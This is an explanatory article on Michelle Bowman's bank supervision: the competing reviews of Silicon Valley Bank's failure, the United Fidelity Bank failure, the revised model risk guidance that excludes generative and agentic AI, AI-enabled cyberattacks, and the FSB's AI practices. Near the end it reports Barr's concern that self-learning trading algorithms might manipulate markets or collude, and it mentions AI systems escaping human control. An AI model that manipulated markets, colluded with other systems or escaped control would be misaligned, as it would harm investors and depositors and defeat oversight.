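Barr's review came out seven weeks after the failure and drew on the Fed's own records and interviews with its staff. It blamed the looser rules of 2019, which Bowman had voted for, and a change in supervisory culture under Quarles. It estimated that under the old liquidity requirement SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 percent short two months later. But it also said that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure," though they would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The review also found that staff felt they needed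 more evidence than before to issue a finding or take enforcement action, and that some therefore delayed or did nothing.

Within two months, Bowman objected that the report was "the product of one board member" and that the other governors had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*. Her own review began in early 2026, and she gave the work to Starling, a consulting firm that applies behavioral science to risk management. Starling's first report mainly assessed three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Starling's founder had also interviewed several of SVB's independent directors, whose side he thought was missing from the earlier accounts.

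Bowman presented the first findings in September 2026. Supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. They did not act because nobody was sure who had the authority to decide, and because examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to make a mistake. The review rejected the idea that the 2018 tailoring law had caused the delays. It also cleared Quarles, who had stepped down as vice chair in October 2021. It found no sign that social media had set off the run, since 96 percent of the related posts appeared after the failure was inevitable.

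In October, Bowman added that examiners had issued 54 formal findings to SVB between 2019 and its failure, none of which required it to address its core financial risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). That supports her view that supervisors focused on the wrong things. But Barr's review described findings about the bank's liquidity stress tests, emergency funding plan and interest-rate model. These findings were procedural, in that they told SVB to measure its risks better rather than reduce them, but they still concerned liquidity and interest rates, the two risks that destroyed the bank.

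The finding about tailoring addresses only part of Barr's argument. It concerns delays in supervision, but Barr also argued in his review that the 2019 rules left SVB with lower capital and liquidity requirements. It can be true both that examiners could have acted under the looser rules and that those rules made the bank more vulnerable. The date Quarles left also does little to settle whether his policies were to blame, because staff can keep habits they learned under a previous boss. The two reviews describe much the same hesitation among examiners, but Barr attributes it to Quarles's policies, while Starling attributes it to a "long-standing" culture and confused lines of authority.

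Starling's second interim report found that supervisors had taken substantial action, but that it failed to fix SVB's problems because the Board and the Reserve Banks shared responsibility. This is compatible with the first report, since a bank can receive dozens of warnings without anyone forcing it to change. Still, "failed to act" is a poor summary of the two reports together.

Both reviews came from interested parties. Barr had been in charge of supervision for the eight months before SVB failed, and Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Bowman to end the Starling review because of the firm's links to Quarles. Quarles had chaired a Starling report on supervision that April and written the opening letter for another publication. The senators also noted that the Fed's inspector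 general had named the 2019 rules as a contributing cause of the failure, so Barr is not the only source for that conclusion. Yang reported that in July Warren asked the inspector general to investigate the contract, which she said the Fed had awarded without competitive bidding.

There was a good case for some outside review. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told American Banker that Barr's report failed to mention that SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. However, between two and nine former Fed employees declined to speak to Starling, and the Fed did not release the full report when Bowman announced its findings, so readers could not check her summary against it.

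### Objections to lighter oversight

Barr remained on the Board and became the main internal critic of the changes. In June 2025 he voted against a proposal to loosen a leverage requirement on the largest banks, arguing that it would cut the capital in their banking subsidiaries by about $210 billion and make a failure more likely. Bowman replied that the requirement should be a backstop, and that it discourages banks from holding safe assets such as Treasury bonds when it becomes the main constraint. The agencies adopted a version of the proposal that November. Barr also warned that fewer staff and narrower findings would make it harder for examiners to act before risks built up, and that publishing the stress-test models would help banks game them.

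On examinations, Bowman responds that "more findings do not equal better supervision," and she cites SVB as proof. After the first Starling report, the Fed also told examination teams to send supervision leaders a monthly list of issues they were unsure whether to act on. This is a sensible response to hesitation, but whether it works depends on how quickly a smaller staff in Washington can answer and whether examiners still look closely enough at a bank's procedures to have doubts.

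Warren called the Starling findings "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history" that would clear the way for deregulation and another failure like SVB's. Bowman said the review was "not about assigning blame" and was meant to keep the Fed from repeating its mistakes. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had predicted in June that the review would support what Bowman was already saying in speeches. It did support her on the main points, which makes it weaker as independent confirmation of her views but does not make it wrong. Graham Steele, a Treasury official under Biden, thought the causes were already clear enough and feared that the report would become a pretext for changes in policy or personnel.

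House Democrats raised a more recent bank failure. On November 27, 2026, the OCC closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana, which had about $5.9 billion in assets. The FDIC expects to lose $1.83 billion. Bowman and the other regulators testified to the House Financial Services Committee four days later, but their written statements did not mention the failure (Donovan, 2026, *The failure none of the regulators mentioned*). Bowman's statement covered SVB, the finished stress-test rule and the capital rules, which she expected to complete "shortly." Representative Bill Foster of Illinois asked the witnesses when they had realized the loss would be so large. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said the bank's September report had not shown its capital to be critically low. The same report showed $2.14 billion of apartment loans on which the bank had stopped counting interest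 as income, up from $121,000 a year earlier.

The OCC supervised United Fidelity, so the failure is little evidence about Bowman's examiners, but it does bear on her policies. Bad loans on that scale are a material financial risk, and regulators who had promised to concentrate on such risks did not prevent a very costly failure. The Fed may also have had a role, since it generally supervises the companies that own federal savings banks, and FDIC Chairman Travis Hill said United Fidelity's poor assets were heavily tied to its parent's related interests. At $5.9 billion, the bank was also just under the new size limit for 18-month examinations. The limit had changed only two months earlier, too recently to explain the failure, and a bank must also be in good condition to qualify. But United Fidelity's troubled loans grew from almost nothing to more than a third of its assets within a year,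 less than the 18 months that the longer cycle allows between examinations.

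## Artificial intelligence in Bowman's speeches and supervisory policy

Bowman wants examiners to focus on material financial risks when they review a bank's use of AI, as they now do with its other activities. She argued for a permissive AI policy before she became Vice Chair for Supervision, and she began to put one into effect in 2026.

### From a governor's argument to supervisory policy

Bowman set out her position on AI in November 2024, at a Washington symposium on the American and Japanese financial systems. She noted that financial firms had been using AI for some time before chatbots drew wide attention, and that its influence could grow as the technology became cheaper and new sources of data appeared. She thought it could help catch fraud and widen access to credit. She urged regulators to be open to AI and warned that too much caution could push it out of banks and into less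 regulated companies. Laws on fair lending and data privacy already applied to banks that used AI, so she wanted regulators to look for gaps before writing new rules.

Bowman was then a governor under Barr and had no control over what examiners asked of banks. She had that control by August 2025, when she criticized regulators at a blockchain conference in Wyoming for "an overly cautious mindset" toward new technology. The speech was mostly about digital assets, and its most noticed proposal was to let Fed staff own small amounts of cryptocurrency so that they would understand it.

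On April 27, 2026, Bowman addressed a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators. The Fed published the speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), on May 1, after that week's FOMC meeting. She argued that to control the risks of AI, a bank and its supervisors need to know how each tool is used. She said they should ask whether the task is material, how many employees can use the tool, and whether its use directly affects customers, as in a credit decision.

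In July, Bowman (2026) concluded in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* that low-risk uses of AI should get "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch." A week later she returned to lending, saying that AI could expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman: AI can expand credit access*.

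Bowman has consistently preferred to give banks latitude and has argued that regulators' caution has drawbacks of its own. In 2024 she was asking others to be open-minded, but in 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies rewrote an important piece of guidance. Since April 2026 she has also spent much more time on cyberattacks.

### The model risk management guidance

The rewritten document is the model risk management guidance, which advises banks on how to test and control their quantitative models. The Fed and the OCC issued the earlier version in 2011, after a financial crisis in which many banks' models had badly underestimated losses. The agencies defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates. A formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is one example.

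Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to keep an inventory of its models and document how each one worked and where it was unreliable. People who had not built the model were supposed to check its logic and data, and to keep comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes once the bank was using it. The board and senior managers were responsible for making sure this was done. The guidance was advisory, but examiners judged banks by it.

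The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC issued the revised guidance on April 17, 2026. Ten days later, Bowman said that supervisors had gradually extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose. The new guidance "applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications," so banks should still test and control these systems. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or to agentic AI, which carries out a task in several steps with little human direction.

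There is a good technical argument for leaving these systems out. The older procedures assume that a bank can inspect a model and compare its output with a right answer. A bank that rents a language model usually can't see how the developer trained it, and the developer may replace it at short notice. The model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a document has no single correct summary to compare the model's summary with. These are also reasons for a bank to be careful, and a regulator could have responded by writing tests that suit these models.

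A bank that uses generative AI therefore has to rely on other controls. Bowman said she expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support that use, but did not list them. They would include the bank's own rules about who may use a system and for what, and the agencies' guidance on managing outside vendors. The agencies are also simplifying the vendor guidance because Bowman considers it vague. Lending, privacy and consumer protection laws apply whatever technology a bank uses. For now, banks have more freedom than before but are less sure what examiners will expect.

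### A document summarizer and a credit model

A bank with 30 employees might buy a generative tool that summarizes loan documents. Even under the 2011 definition, the tool would arguably not have been a model, because it produces text rather than an estimate. But an examiner who read the definition broadly could have asked for an independent validation, which a bank that small had no way to carry out. Examiners can no longer base that request on the model guidance.

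The bank still has to find out what the vendor does with customers' information, restrict access to the tool, and have a loan officer check each summary against the original. An officer who reads the document will notice if the summary leaves out an earlier claim on a borrower's land. But if officers get used to the tool and stop reading the documents, they see only the facts that the summaries include, and a low-risk use becomes a material one even though the software has not changed.

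Now take a large bank with a conventional statistical model that estimates each applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history. The guidance still covers it. Suppose the model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year:

- predicted defaults: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200
- actual defaults: 300, or one and a half times the forecast

The bank has to find out whether the economy changed, the data were wrong or the model was badly built, and then correct the model or limit its use. It must also be able to explain individual decisions, because federal law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons.

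If the large bank uses a generative system to read applicants' bank statements and feeds the results into its credit model, the guidance covers the credit model but not the system that supplies its data. If a generative system made the whole credit decision, the guidance would not cover any of it, although a mistake would do at least as much harm. Bowman's own principle is that a system's use and materiality should determine how closely a bank controls it, but the agencies drew the line in the guidance by type of technology. She would presumably answer that the other controls can be as strict as the use requires. That depends on how examiners apply them, which outsiders will mostly not see.

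According to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, some state attorneys general warned Congress in September about AI's threat to the financial system. They asked it to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

### Mythos and AI-enabled attacks

The arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, made cybersecurity a prominent topic in Bowman's speeches. In her April speech, she said that banks could use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but that criminals could also use it to find a way in. She said that similar tools would follow within weeks or months.

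Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on speed. After someone finds a flaw, defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine they missed. Faster discovery leaves banks less time for this work. This is especially hard on small banks, which usually run software from outside vendors and have to wait for the vendor to fix it. A bank without access to the best tools may also learn of a flaw only after an attacker does. Bowman said banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access to Mythos. Earlier in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, had called in the largest banks to discuss the model.

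On September 29 she gave opening remarks at the Community Bank Cyber Workshop (2026), an annual Federal Reserve event. Her advice to banks was conventional, according to Bao (2026) on Wallstreetcn. She wanted them to

- keep an up-to-date list of their equipment and software
- use login checks that a fake website or email cannot defeat
- control who can get into which systems
- find flaws and install corrections promptly

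These priorities are sensible even against an attacker with an advanced model, because AI makes known kinds of attack faster and cheaper, and a bank has to know which systems it owns before it can repair them.

Bowman also wants boards and senior managers to take an active part in preventing attacks rather than leave it to technicians, American Banker reported. She acknowledged that preparing could be a heavy burden for community banks, and said the Fed was adjusting its technology examinations to each bank's risks and to new threats. Regulators had already paused some cybersecurity examinations to give banks time to address weaknesses that the latest models had exposed, according to a Bloomberg report that Bao cited. The pause lets a bank's few security specialists fix flaws instead of answering examiners' questions. It also removes, at a dangerous time, an outside check that the banks with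 the weakest defenses are most likely to need.

Bowman mainly asks government agencies to coordinate. In April she said that agencies should follow new developments together, tell banks promptly about unusual risks, and keep revising their approach with advice from the industry. By November she was urging law enforcement and other agencies to work together to close off the routes that criminals use for fraud, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Board Gov. Michelle Bowman Flags Bank Cyber Risks* (2026). She has not called for limits on developing or releasing models like Mythos, over which bank regulators have no authority.

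### The Financial Stability Board's report

Bowman also chairs the committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. In late 2025 she started work there on sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the drafting. Bowman had expected a draft in the third quarter of 2026, but the Financial Stability Board (2026) published its consultation report early, on June 10.

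The report contains 12 practices, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*. The first four cover how an institution governs AI as a whole, and the next six cover the risks of individual systems during development and use. The FSB illustrates the practices with case studies. The practices are recommendations, since the FSB cannot make law, and Bowman stressed that they are not the only responsible way to use AI.

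The report echoes Bowman's own priorities in calling for lighter treatment of low-risk uses and for proportionality, the international term for what she calls tailoring. When she opened the FSB's online event on July 7, she asked for comments on whether the practices were too prescriptive or failed to allow for smaller institutions, and on where the draft might have missed material risks. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* quotes her as saying that the report "establishes clear safeguards." The FSB planned to finish it by the end of 2026 and deliver it to the G20, the group of large economies that the United States chairs this year.

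### Barr's wider list of risks

Michael Barr, who has criticized Bowman's lighter supervision in general, has given AI more attention than most central bankers have. His address in Milan on November 16, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, was his fourth speech in a year to deal only with AI.

Barr and Bowman both expect AI to bring real benefits. In *AI and Central Banking* (2025), Barr told an audience in Singapore that the Fed had long been exploring it for its own work. Both officials also worry about attackers who use AI and about how companies are paying for the AI boom. In Milan, Barr put AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets at more than $3 trillion and said that complicated financing made it harder for investors to see who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed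 $3 trillion* (2026). Bowman had given a similar warning six days earlier at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Bowman and Barr differ over whether American regulators are more likely to be too strict or too lax. A few months after Bowman complained of excessive caution, Barr said he feared the United States would "let that pendulum swing too far" and lower its guardrails, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025) reported. He spoke five months before the agencies revised the model guidance, so he was describing a general direction rather than that decision.

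Barr also looks at dangers that arise between institutions. If many traders rely on a few similar AI models, they may all sell at once. Self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets or collude. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that he was concerned about AI agents acting for bank customers. A bank may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorized an agent to move money, and even authorized agents could speed up a bank run.

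Bowman's approach handles these cases less well. Banks that judge their own uses of AI by materiality can reasonably conclude that each use is low-risk, even if they all depend on the same model. In a run, the AI agents would belong to the depositors, so a bank could govern its own AI perfectly and still lose its deposits. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was fast even without such agents. However, Barr was describing things that could happen, and a supervisor can't easily write an examination procedure for them, whereas an examiner can readily ask Bowman's questions about who uses a tool and for what. The two approaches could be combined. The FSB report partly does this by focusing on AI risks that matter for financial stability, though it addresses its advice to individual institutions.

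Barr has also discussed AI's effects well outside banking. Barr (2026) addressed its effect on jobs in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* In September he said that AI had not yet materially affected the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare for it to do so, according to Campbell (2026) in *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*. In November he spoke about artificial intelligence and inequality (2026).

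Bowman's speeches on AI policy contain little like this. She ended the April speech by saying that the implications of AI "extend far beyond the banking and financial systems," but did not specify them. She did not discuss mass unemployment, political manipulation or AI systems that escape human control in that speech or in her July remarks to the FSB. Her November comments on AI and inflation covered the wider economy but not risks of this kind. Her job only partly explains this. The April and July speeches were about AI in the financial system, but she and Barr have the same vote on the FOMC and the same legal duty to consider employment.
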